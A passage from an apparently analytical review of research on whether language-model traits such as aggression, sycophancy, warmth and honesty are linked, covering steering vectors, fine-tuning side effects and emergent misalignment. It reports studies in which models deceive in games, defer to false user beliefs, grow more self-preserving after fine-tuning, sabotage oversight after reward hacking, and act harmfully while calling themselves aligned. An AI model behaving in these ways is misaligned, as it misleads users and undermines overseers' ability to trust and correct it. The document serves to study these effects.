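"Aggression" could refer to at least three behaviours: using hostile language, escalating a simulated conflict, and harming rivals in a game. A model might easily show one without the others. For example, a model playing a head of state could order an attack in polite language, and one playing a rude comedian could insult people without harming anyone.

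Post-trained models may use hostile language so rarely in ordinary conversation that almost all of them score near zero on aggression. Carter and colleagues call this a floor effect, and it leaves hardly any differences between models to correlate with other measures. Instructing the models to be hostile would raise the scores, but the test might then measure obedience rather than aggression.

Games can have a similar problem. Carter and colleagues distinguish weak situations, in which individuals behave differently, from strong ones, which push them all towards the same behaviour. If a game can only be won by eliminating rivals, even a model that isn't especially aggressive may attack. A better test would let models win or reach a settlement without attacking.

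Results can also depend on a model's skill. *Lies We Can See* (2026) tests 12 models in a game based on *Among Us*, in which an imposter tries to defeat the other players without getting caught. Winning as the imposter takes planning as well as a willingness to deceive or attack. Win rates correlated only weakly with honesty scores on MASK (r = −0.16), though with only 12 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.45. Gemma4-26B and Kimi-K2.5 had similar honesty scores, 55 and 58, but won 36.5% and 66.7% of their games.

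To find out whether aggression is one trait, researchers would have to test the same models on all three behaviours and check whether the models rank similarly on each. Until there are such results, a correlation between "aggression" and deference applies only to the test of aggression that was used.

### Are agreeable characters more sycophantic?

Some studies propose links between deference and other traits. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested whether models become more sycophantic when they play agreeable characters. They wrote 275 personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 open-weight models with up to 20 billion parameters. Each model rated every persona on 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then played the persona and responded to 4,950 user opinions, which typically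 ended with a question like "Don't you agree?" A program scored the model's agreement by looking for keywords in its responses.

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B and 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B.

The exceptions are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seem. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, so its agreement couldn't vary. Qwen 3 0.6B, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B also gave the personas very similar ratings for agreeableness, and may not have been able to distinguish them. GPT-OSS 20B distinguished the personas clearly and had a correlation of −0.48, but its agreement rate had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across personas, so the negative correlation reflects very small differences in behaviour.

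A bigger problem is that the study may be measuring one trait twice. The questionnaire measures whether a character prefers to avoid conflict, and the behavioural test measures whether the character avoids disagreeing. The same model both rates the character and plays it. A high correlation then shows that the model plays the character consistently, but it isn't strong evidence that two separate traits go together.

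The behavioural test also doesn't measure honesty, despite the title. An agreeable character who endorses a user's political opinion may actually share it. To show that niceness makes a model less truthful, Shah and colleagues would have needed questions with known answers and a separate check of what the model believed.

Agreeable characters weren't especially sycophantic compared with the ordinary assistant, either. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 36% of opinions without a persona, but only 5% on average with one. In most of the models, personas generally reduced agreement, and the agreeable ones reduced it less. (The abstract gives a largest effect of 2.33 standard deviations between agreeable and disagreeable personas, but the largest in the results is 1.28.)

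In *The Personality Illusion*, by contrast, agreeable personas had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy. Sycophancy there meant changing an answer under pressure, whereas Shah and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with an opinion in the first place. If these are different behaviours, the two results don't conflict, and calling both sycophancy is a jingle fallacy. The studies also used different models and personas, which could also explain the different results.

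Shah and colleagues' correlations are also across personas, not across models. Training a model to be warmer is a better test of whether changing one trait changes the other.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, suggested that sycophancy is a mixture of human personality traits. For example, it might combine high agreeableness with low conscientiousness. They derived directions for sycophancy and six personality traits in four small models, using 200 pairs of contrasting prompts for each, and compared the directions by cosine similarity.

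Sycophancy was closest to extraversion, and had little or no similarity to conscientiousness, openness or emotionality. It was also noticeably similar to honesty-humility, which is strange because people who score high on that trait are less inclined to flatter. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty, one part of the trait, may explain the similarity.

A simpler explanation is that the prompts had a similar style. If the examples of extraversion and sycophancy were both enthusiastic, their directions would be similar even if the traits were unrelated. Jain and colleagues say they need more varied prompts to reduce this overlap. They had also planned, but not yet run, experiments to test their proposal directly by adding a mixture of trait directions and checking whether the model becomes more sycophantic.

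## Does steering one trait move the others?

Comparing directions inside a model can show which traits it represents in similar ways, but not how changing one trait affects another. To learn that, researchers have to change one trait and measure the others. Steering is a quick way to do this because it doesn't change the model's weights. Most experiments so far use the Big Five traits, so they are better evidence on whether traits in general are linked than on deference or honesty.

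### How a steering vector works

While a language model processes a token, it holds a long list of numbers, called the activation, which each layer of the network updates. In Llama-3-8B the list has 4,096 numbers. To make a steering vector for openness, researchers record the activations at one layer while the model processes text typical of a very open person, and again with text typical of a closed-minded one. Then they subtract the averages:

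v = (mean activation on high-openness text) − (mean activation on low-openness text).

Anything the two sets of text have in common, such as English grammar, cancels out. Anything that differs between them stays in the vector, even if it has nothing to do with openness. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the activation h while the model writes its answer:

h′ = h + αv.

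A positive α should make the answers more open, and a negative α less open.

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) made vectors for all five traits in this way, using 5,000 texts for each end of each trait, and scaled every vector to a length of 1. The cosine between openness and extraversion was 0.68, which for vectors of this length means that moving the activation ten units along the openness vector also moves it 6.8 units along the extraversion vector. The cosine was −0.48 between openness and neuroticism, and only 0.04 between conscientiousness and extraversion.

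Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so most of these overlaps are not due to chance. But they could come from the texts. If the open characters in the texts also tend to be outgoing, the openness vector will include some extraversion.

### Raising openness

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) measured how steering one trait with such vectors affects the others. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on each trait and asked the models interview-style questions from a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. The effect of steering is the average rating when steering up minus the average when steering down, so it can't exceed 4 points.

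Steering Llama on openness changed its openness by 3.1 points and its neuroticism by −3.5. The side effect was larger than the intended effect.

Bhandari and colleagues then turned the five vectors until they were all at right angles to each other, which removes the overlap completely. Openness now changed by 2.9 points and neuroticism by −3.0. The table gives the effects of all five of these vectors on Llama.

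| Steered trait | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 1.90 | −3.00 |
| Extraversion | 1.88 | 3.00 | 1.25 | −0.38 | −2.50 |
| Agreeableness | 2.89 | 2.44 | 3.67 | 2.78 | −3.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.44 | −1.11 | 2.56 | 2.89 | −2.00 |
| Neuroticism | −1.38 | −1.63 | −3.13 | −2.50 | 3.25 |

In the openness row, the four side effects average 2.65 points in size, or 91% of the intended effect. Across all five rows, the side effects average 69% of the intended effect. Apart from the link between conscientiousness and extraversion, the desirable traits rise together while neuroticism falls. Zierahn and colleagues found something similar in questionnaires, where four of the Big Five traits merged into one.

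Ministral also showed strong side effects. Its neuroticism vector changed neuroticism by only 0.7 points, while its agreeableness vector changed neuroticism by −3.3. Oddly, making Ministral disagreeable made it seem more neurotic than steering it towards neuroticism did.

A sample answer from the earlier paper suggests how this can happen. When researchers asked a model steered towards low agreeableness about a friend who turned up late to help with a move, it answered, "I'm not happy with this! I've been waiting for him all day". A careful human reader could rate that as both disagreeable and upset.

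The ratings may also exaggerate the links. Every score in the openness row is a multiple of a tenth, and every score in the other rows is a multiple of a ninth or an eighth. These fractions match the number of questions about each steered trait in the standard 44-question Big Five inventory. So GPT-4o-mini seems to have rated all five traits from the same eight to ten answers, which makes a halo effect quite possible. The change from −3.5 to −3.0 would then be based on about ten answers and could easily be chance.

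But a halo effect can't be the whole explanation. Bhandari and colleagues also removed the overlap from one vector at a time. Steering Llama with the resulting conscientiousness vector lowered conscientiousness by 3.0 points instead of raising it, apparently because the procedure had flipped the vector. It also raised extraversion by 2.3 points, but the other three traits changed by 0.22 at most. So the judge could tell some traits apart when the answers differed in only some of them.

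### Why right angles are not enough

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.68 are 47° apart, so turning each one 21.5° away from the other puts them at right angles. The new openness vector still has a cosine of 0.93 with the old one, and of 0.37 with the old extraversion vector. It is mostly the same vector, so it isn't surprising that it has mostly the same effects. Bhandari and colleagues report that their perpendicular vectors kept between 83% and 94% of the original signal.

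There is also a deeper reason. A steering vector describes how activations differ between two kinds of text that the model *processes*. It doesn't describe how the later layers turn an activation into the text that the model *writes*. For a small push along the openness vector v_O, the change in neuroticism is roughly

ΔN ≈ α (g_N · v_O),

where g_N is the direction in which a push raises neuroticism fastest. Putting the vectors at right angles guarantees that v_N · v_O = 0, but g_N can point in a different direction from v_N.

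For example, let v_O = (1, 0), v_N = (0, 1) and g_N = (−0.6, 0.8). The two steering vectors are at right angles, but steering the model one unit along v_O still lowers its neuroticism by 0.6.

A better test would be to look for a direction that raises openness and is at right angles to g_N. If researchers could raise openness along that direction without affecting neuroticism, and the model still wrote normal text, the two traits would be separable after all. This is similar to breeding animals for a combination of traits that runs against a correlation, to see whether the traits can be separated.

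Making the vectors right-angled also made Llama's answers less fluent. On a five-point scale, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when researchers steered openness up, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when they steered it down. The part that the vectors share may help keep the text natural.

### Do the side effects follow the human pattern?

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, ran a broader test on 13 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They made each vector from 1,000 short statements, such as "I like to see the best in others", half expressing the trait and half its opposite. They searched for the layer and strength that changed the trait most while the text stayed fluent. They then steered the models at ten strengths, from zero to the best one, and asked them open-ended questions about what they would do in various situations.

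The intended trait usually changed almost linearly with steering strength. In 89% of cases, a straight line accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the trait. This was true of only 41% of the side effects.

Blas and colleagues compared the side effects with a model of human personality that groups the Big Five into two broader traits. *Stability* combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, and *plasticity* combines extraversion and openness. This grouping predicts four links between pairs of Big Five traits. They counted a link as present only if steering either trait, up or down, moved both as predicted.

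| Predicted link | Models that showed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness rises with conscientiousness | 10 |
| Agreeableness falls as neuroticism rises | 9 |
| Extraversion rises with openness | 4 |
| Conscientiousness falls as neuroticism rises | 1 |

No model showed all four links, and Blas and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a gap between what models learn and human psychology. But the test is strict, because each link depends on four correlations. If their signs were random and independent, a link would pass about one time in sixteen, but links passed 24 times out of 52. The side effects therefore follow the human pattern much more often than they would by chance, though not reliably enough to predict what will happen in a given model.

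Blas and colleagues also calculate a "leakage" score, which is 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Gemma 3 12B. They describe it as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but their formula averages correlations. A trait that rises from 3.00 to 3.05 in even steps has a correlation of 1 with the steered trait, even though it has barely moved. A leakage of 0.7 therefore means the other traits move fairly consistently with the steered trait, not that they move 70% as far.

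### Reports of independent directions

Other researchers, Frising and Balcells (2025), report in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* that the directions for different traits are nearly independent, lying at nearly right angles to each other. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-question Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, then recorded the model's activations as it answered ordinary questions in character. They used linear regression, rather than subtracting averages, to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

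The difference in method could be enough to explain why they found so little overlap. Suppose that a model represents openness and extraversion at right angles and equally strongly, but that the two traits correlate at ρ across the characters in the texts. Subtracting averages then mixes some extraversion into the openness vector, and some openness into the extraversion vector. The cosine between them is

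2ρ / (1 + ρ²).

If ρ = 0.4, this is 0.69, about the same as the 0.68 that Bhandari and colleagues found. A regression can ignore extraversion when it predicts openness, so in this simple case it would give a cosine of zero for the same model and the same texts. (Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of characters with equal scores before fitting, which makes the regression less able to do this.)

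They also fitted many weights to little data. Ten questions per trait allow only 41 different scores, while each direction in this model has 8,192 weights. Weights that partly fit noise tend to look unrelated across traits. The directions did capture some real information about each trait, because they separated adjectives for its high and low ends.

Frising and Balcells didn't measure the effect of steering on other traits, so their results don't rule out strong behavioural side effects. They asked the model to choose five of ten statements about itself, and steering on extraversion shifted its choices towards the outgoing or the reserved ones. But steering had no effect when the prompt also described a character, and it had little visible effect on open-ended answers.

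Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, measured side effects. They made ten vectors for Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of each trait, and called them "approximately orthogonal", meaning close to right angles. Their own figures don't fit that description very well. The cosine was 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless".

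Their main test of independence varied the push towards "compassionate" while keeping the push towards "outgoing" constant. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. This is decent evidence that pushing towards compassion has little effect on extraversion in that model. But the test covers only one pair of traits, and it couldn't have shown much about the effect of extraversion on agreeableness, because agreeableness was already at 91 without any push towards compassion.

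Feng and colleagues also tested a pair of traits with overlapping vectors. Steering towards "nervous" raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, so the side effect was 18% of the intended effect. When they added the "inventive" vector as well, carelessness rose by the sum of the increases that the two vectors had caused separately, so the combined side effect could have been predicted from the separate tests.

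### Models, measures or judges?

A side effect of 18% is much smaller than the average of 69% in Llama. Differences between the models seem unlikely to be the main reason. Blas and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama model in which agreeableness and neuroticism changed each other by 3.1 points, and found no consistent link between those two traits.

Differences in measurement seem more important. Feng and colleagues probably measured carelessness with questions about carelessness, because their unsteered model scored 2.8 on it both in this test and in their test of the "careless" vector itself. Bhandari and colleagues seem to have rated all five traits on answers to questions about just one. An answer about painting can easily give a vague good or bad impression of someone's neuroticism. Feng and colleagues also tested only a few selected pairs of traits, unlike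 Bhandari and colleagues.

Better judges alone might not solve the problem. Feng and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of 200 answers with those of three human experts and found an average correlation of 0.91. But they only compared ratings of the same trait. The correlation shows that the judge can recognise nervousness, but they didn't test whether it can tell a nervous answer from a careless one.

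Researchers could settle the question by steering one model with one set of vectors, measuring each trait with its own questions, and having a different judge rate each trait without knowing which vector was used. If the side effects stayed near 69%, the measurements would be unlikely to explain them. Vennemeyer and colleagues' results suggest that large side effects are not inevitable, since steering Qwen towards sycophantic agreement hardly changed how often it praised users.

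### Steering a single feature

A steering vector made from averages can contain several traits. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) tried to avoid this by using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. They used an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. For each Big Five trait, they compared 500 pairs of reactions. The two reactions in a pair were to the same situation, one typical of a high scorer and the other of a low scorer. They then picked a single feature that distinguished the high-scorer reactions from the low-scorer ones and changed the model's answers in the expected way.

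They then steered each feature up and down and gave the model a test of social abilities. The table shows how often it answered correctly.

| Steered feature | Ability | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 29% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeableness | Decision-making | 49% | 47% | 42% |
| Agreeableness | Detail management | 54% | 50% | 37% |
| Extraversion | Expressive skill | 41% | 45% | 52% |
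| Extraversion | Rule-following | 61% | 56% | 51% |
| Extraversion | Ethical competence | 63% | 46% | 36% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that each trait brings both benefits and costs, as in people. For agreeableness, however, the benefits appear almost entirely when a more agreeable model is compared with a less agreeable one. Steering the model to be more agreeable didn't improve its anger management over the unsteered model's, and it made decision-making and attention to detail worse. Conscientiousness had no visible costs, since all eleven abilities listed for it improved at least slightly.

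Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The scores for organisational skill are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the test had only eleven questions, so a fall from 55% to 45% would mean one more wrong answer. The effect of extraversion on ethical competence is harder to dismiss as chance, because it is large and seems to have been measured with about 70 questions.

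Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a change in personality affects honesty, but it is still a poor test of that. It measures whether a model chooses the right answer in a social scenario, and a model could do that well and still lie. Zhang and colleagues don't report how each feature affected the other four Big Five traits, so we don't know whether single features have fewer side effects than ordinary vectors.

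### Steering two traits at once

If one trait reliably falls when another rises, it should be hard to raise both. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 19 traits, including sycophancy, hallucination, anger, impoliteness and the Big Five, in Qwen3-8B. For each of the 171 possible pairs, they added both traits' vectors at once.

They compared each trait's score in a combination with its score when steered alone. A combination was "constructive" if both traits stayed above 50 out of 100 and neither lost more than 20 points. It was "destructive" if both lost more than 20 points. In a "dominant" combination, one trait remained strong while the other weakened.

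The result depended on how strongly the model expressed the traits before steering. Three of the 19 traits were defaults, which the model already expressed strongly, and the other 16 were weak until Zeng and colleagues steered them. Some pairs of weak traits were destructive, but none of the 51 pairs that included a default were.

The loss in the destructive pairs may come from too strong a push rather than from a conflict between the traits. Adding two vectors of equal length at right angles pushes the activation 1.41 times as far as adding one of them, and 1.83 times as far if their cosine is 0.68. A default trait may survive such a push because it never needed steering. Adding a random vector of the same length to each trait vector would show how much of the loss comes from the strength of the push.

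Paired steering tests whether a model can express two traits together, which is a separate question from whether steering one trait changes the other. The model may be able to express both whether steering each trait raises the other or has no effect on it.

### When the text breaks down

Strong steering can make a model's answers unusable, and faulty text can look like a change in personality. Zhang and colleagues compared their single features with ordinary vectors made from averages. When they used one of these vectors to make the model more neurotic, its neuroticism score rose from 0.21 to 0.93, but only 14% of its answers were usable. In one failed answer, it repeated more than twenty times that it felt stuck and didn't know what to do.

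If steering leaves a model unable to write properly, a judge rating its answer on all five traits would probably find it neurotic, disorganised and unsociable. The three traits would seem linked, but only because the writing had deteriorated. Blas and colleagues guard against this by limiting the search to fluent text, though a fluency check can miss text that is grammatical but strange.

Steering strength matters even when the text stays fluent. Blas and colleagues measure it in units of half the distance between the average activations for statements high and low in a trait. For openness in Gemma 3 12B, the highest useful strength was eight units, or four times the full distance between the two averages. Models probably don't differ that much naturally.

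Small pushes are therefore more informative. A side effect caused by broken text should appear mainly at high steering strengths, whereas a genuine link between traits should also appear at low ones. In PERSONA, carelessness rose by 7.7 points with the first unit of the "nervous" vector and by another 7.7 with the second, a steady increase that looks more like a genuine link.

### From one model to many

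Steering compares a model with an altered version of itself, so even a perfectly measured side effect is not a behavioural syndrome. Like the testosterone implants in juncos, steering can reveal a shared cause that explains little of the natural differences between individuals.

Suppose that each model has a natural level of openness, o, and that openness lowers neuroticism one for one in every model:

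N = −o + u,

where u is everything else that affects neuroticism. Steering would find the same side effect in every model. If o and u are unrelated and both have a variance of 1 across models, openness and neuroticism will correlate at −0.71. If models differ much less in openness, so that o has a variance of only 0.1, the correlation will be −0.30.

The correlation between openness and neuroticism across models could even be positive. This would happen if developers who make their models more open also happen to do other things that raise neuroticism by more than the added openness lowers it. Raising openness in any single model would still make that model less neurotic.

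If steering one trait doesn't change another, that doesn't rule out a syndrome either, because traits with separate mechanisms can correlate across models if careful developers train for both.

Steering results are more useful to someone who wants to change a model. If raising agreeableness lowers attention to detail in a particular model, its developer has good reason to check for that side effect, regardless of how other models behave. The side effect might differ under another method, because a steering vector adds the same push to every answer, while further training can teach a model to behave differently in different situations.

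To connect steering with syndromes, researchers would have to measure where different unsteered models fall along a steering vector and test whether that position predicts both traits. This is difficult with unrelated models because their activations don't share the same dimensions. It would be easier with many models fine-tuned from one base, and researchers already use steering vectors to track how fine-tuning changes a model. If the models that moved furthest along the agreeableness vector were also the most deferential and the least honest, the vector would be a plausible shared cause of these differences between models.

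## Does training one trait change the others?

Developers usually change a model's character by training it further rather than by steering it. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model gives answers like those in a set of examples. The examples don't specify most of its other behaviour, so traits that nobody meant to change may change too, as in selective breeding.

### Training models to be warmer

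In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether friendlier models make more mistakes. They started with 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations containing 3,667 answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in a warmer style, with more empathy and informal language, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

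Before this training, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% on four sets of questions with known answers. After it, average error rates were higher on all four sets.

| Questions about | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

After adjustment for differences between models and tasks, the average rise was 7.43 points. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe particular models and conditions. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026), which has the same title, quotes a warm model's answer about whether coughing prevents a heart attack. The answer includes the phrase "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

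The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. When the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points.

To test sycophancy, the researchers added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the warm models and the originals made more mistakes, but the warm models' error rate rose more. It was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' on questions with neither a belief nor an emotion, 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

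So most of the gap was there even when the user had expressed no belief to defer to. The rest may not need a separate explanation. In the main regression, warmth training multiplies the odds of an error by e^0.4266, or about 1.53, which would raise an error rate of 20% to 27.7%, but one of 40% to 50.5%. If false beliefs make the questions harder for every model, the same change in odds produces a wider gap in error rates.

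Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether the training had simply damaged the models. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but the average effect fell only to 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

The most informative control trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning on these conversations does not by itself make those models much less accurate. Instructing the same three models to be warm also tended to increase errors, but less consistently than training them to be warm did.

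### Warmth or the training text?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training text causes most of the decline. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, either with the original answers or with warm rewrites. On the four sets of questions that both studies used, models trained on the warm rewrites scored higher than those trained on the original answers in seven of 12 comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. DeepSeek's score on trivia, for example, fell from 49% to 44% after training on the warm rewrites and to 35% after training on the original answers.

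Model size may explain why the two studies disagree. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, whereas the cold control covered only larger models. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any fine-tuning. An instruction to be direct and concise may also protect accuracy, in which case the difference between warm and cold models overstates the harm from warmth.

Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test could hardly have detected an effect of warmth, because their models already agreed with the user more than 93% of the time before training. Another of their experiments suggests that warmth does reduce honesty. They trained models on the same set of questions, with answers that were either all warm or in a tone suited to the subject. The warm models scored lower on honesty in all three cases, by 0.15, 0.29 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the tone for questions about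 sycophancy was "firm", so the comparison models were also trained to disagree with users.

Warmth training probably makes larger models more likely to accept falsehoods, but this is only weak evidence that warmth and deference are linked. The training answers, rewritten to sound warmer, may have taught deference directly. Making a correction friendlier can easily soften it, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. If many of the others softened corrections, the models learned both traits from the same examples.

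Instructions can at least partly separate warmth from sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, includes a system prompt that instructs models to show proportionate warmth but hold their position under pressure. This prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2%, and that of three other models by roughly half or more, without making any of them worse at acknowledging users' feelings. A more neutral prompt reduced sycophancy further, but the models then failed to acknowledge feelings in 8% to 42% of cases.

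### Raising one trait at a time

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of one could also strengthen the others.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested whether training one trait changes others, using a set of 24 traits. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version without post-training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. For each trait, they fine-tuned a copy of each model on 50 examples and then measured all 24 traits. They also raised the traits in other ways, including system prompts and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own answers according to a judge's score for the trait.

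Training one trait also changed others, typically by about a quarter as much as the intended trait, and some of these changes were unwelcome. In all three models, fine-tuning for cooperation made the model more punitive and increased compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on the researchers' scale. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience increased its self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations.

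Hunter and colleagues then ran a factor analysis of 19 traits across all the altered copies of each model. They found much the same three factors in each model.

| Trait | Loading on its main factor | Other traits on that factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.73 | Narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking |
| Punitiveness | −0.68 | Agreeableness and caring about the user, in the opposite direction |
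| Spitefulness | −0.44 | The same as for punitiveness |
| Honesty and humility | 0.92 | Cooperation, rule-based ethics |

If punitiveness and spitefulness count as aggression, deference, aggression and honesty load mainly on three different factors. The traits could still correlate through smaller loadings on the same factors. The individuals here are altered copies of three models, so the factors describe how traits respond to training and prompting. Models from different developers might show a different pattern.

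Much of the change also had little to do with the trait being trained. The average effect of fine-tuning a model on *other* traits predicted the effect of fine-tuning it on a given trait fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.58). Training on neutral examples moved traits in somewhat similar directions. In Qwen3.5-9B, traits generally drifted towards those of the base version, as though fine-tuning on almost anything undid some of the post-training. Without a neutral control, a rise in sycophancy after warmth training is therefore weak evidence that the two traits are linked.

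A shared cause of the genetic kind should also work in both directions. Under the equation for a correlated response to selection, equally strong selection on either of two traits should change the other by the same amount, relative to how much each trait varies. With fine-tuning, the effects in the two directions were barely related (a rank correlation of 0.18), while with reinforcement learning they were more closely related (0.56). One possible reason for the difference is that a model fine-tuned on written examples learns everything in them, including their tone, while the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the intended trait. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their examples never showed one trait alone, and they ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

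### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples is called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

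The effect of that change suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters. On what Nadaf calls the inference account, training changes the model's estimate of what kind of character is writing. Suppose that a malicious character is k times as likely as an ordinary assistant to write each example. After n examples, the odds that the writer is malicious are

prior odds × k^n.

If the odds start at one to a million and k = 2, they are about even after 20 examples. For code written for a security course, k is close to 1, so the odds barely change. Fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but it may have a similar effect. Alternatively, the examples may happen to alter parts of the network that also control unrelated behaviour.

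Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported evidence for the inference account in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance also made it broadly misaligned, so code was not essential. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers did the same to another model, o3-mini. A reward contains much less information than a written example, which suggests that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

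They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", had become more active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. References to a "bad boy" persona also appeared in some reasoning models' chains of thought.

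Training one trait does not always change the same set of others, and the changes are not hard to reverse. Training models to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. In models trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the resulting misalignment completely.

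### Removing the persona before it takes hold

If fine-tuning brings out a character that the model already represents, blocking that representation should prevent the broad misalignment. Nadaf tried this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, the model processed the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious, so the difference in activations came from the description.

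Nadaf summarised these differences as a *subspace*, a small set of directions in the model's activations. The subspaces for four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine, overlapped by 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout narrow harmful fine-tuning, the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without any harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector of the same length produced none.

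This is good evidence that the subspace can cause misalignment, but it is weaker evidence that the subspace *links* the narrow behaviour to the broad one. To show a link, the model would have to keep giving bad advice in the subject it was learning while behaving well elsewhere. Instead, Nadaf's score for the narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Removing the subspace may simply have kept the model from learning to behave badly at all. (Both scores also come from the same judge's ratings of alignment, so they could hardly move independently.)

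When the subspace was removed only after training, misalignment fell by about a third, perhaps because the model by then had other ways to express it.

Another of Nadaf's results fits the inference account less well. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned written answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues' control did not work at this scale, although a more sensitive measurement of the first training step showed a small difference in the expected direction.

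### One character or several?

A single malicious character would be a very strong trait package. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how consistent that character is. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system.

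| Trained on | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models in the last three rows acted harmfully while describing themselves as aligned. They also rejected their own harmful answers. When the model trained on insecure code chose between its own answer and an alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if that answer was very harmful.

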